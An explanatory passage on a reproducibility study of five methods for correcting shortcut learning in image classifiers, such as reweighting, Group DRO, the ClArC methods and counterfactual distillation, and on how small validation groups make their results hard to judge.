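*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods on data with a near-perfect association between the confounder c and the outcome. In most of the datasets, 98% of the images within one or both classes had the same confounder value. With 800 training images, there were only 8 images of each rare combination of class and confounder.

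Two of the methods work on the link between c and y:

- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains only the last layer of the network, on a balanced set with equal numbers from every combination. The smallest group limits the size of this set, so 8 images per combination would give 32 in total.
- **Group distributionally robust optimisation** (Group DRO) trains on all the images but gives more weight to whichever combinations the network currently predicts worst.

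Two other methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, work on the network's internal representation. Both first find the direction in which the representation changes when the confounder c changes. P-ClArC then replaces each image's component in that direction with a fixed value, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for sensitivity to changes in that direction. P-ClArC can damage the real signal if the network represents the signal and the confounder in overlapping directions.

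The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates new training images. Software alters an image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If the network has relied on a watermark, for example, the software may alter the watermark and leave the face unchanged. The teacher then gives the altered image its original label, and the image is added to the training set as a new example of a rare combination of class and watermark.

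Delzer and Bender found that this method improved generalisation most consistently, and that the three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour (the two ClArC methods and counterfactual distillation) generally did better than the other two. The comparison favours counterfactual distillation by giving it a teacher who already knows which features matter. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, whose time may cost more than labelling c.

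The other four methods need labels for c on at least some images. Where these are missing, developers can try to infer them by clustering attribution maps. Delzer and Bender report that this worked poorly when features were complex or imbalance was severe, which is when developers need it most.

Even with correct labels, it is hard to know whether a correction has worked. The validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, had only two images from each rare combination, so a network's accuracy on each of these groups can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender's main measure averages accuracy over four groups, so a single image can change it by 12.5 percentage points, which is enough to make the wrong version look best.

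If the association is perfect, most of these methods cannot run. Deep feature reweighting and Group DRO need examples of every combination of class and c, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that contains both values of c. Counterfactual distillation can still work because the teacher supplies information that the training data lack.

New data can also enlarge the matched sample if they include more images that break the pattern. In the datasets where both classes had a 98% majority, 16 of the 800 training images broke the pattern, so a matched sample would contain 32 images, 16 that break it and 16 that follow it. Adding 16 more images that break the pattern would double the sample to 64, but adding 784 more that follow it would not increase the sample at all.
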